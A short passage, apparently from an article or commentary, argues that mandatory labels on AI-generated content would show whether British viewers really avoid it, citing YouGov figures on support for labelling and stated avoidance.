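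Labels would make it easier to test whether viewers act on their stated dislike of AI. In Britain, 91% of adults told YouGov that platforms should have to label AI-generated content clearly. If platforms did, some of the 53% who say they would stay away might watch anyway, and studios would learn how much the dislike costs them.
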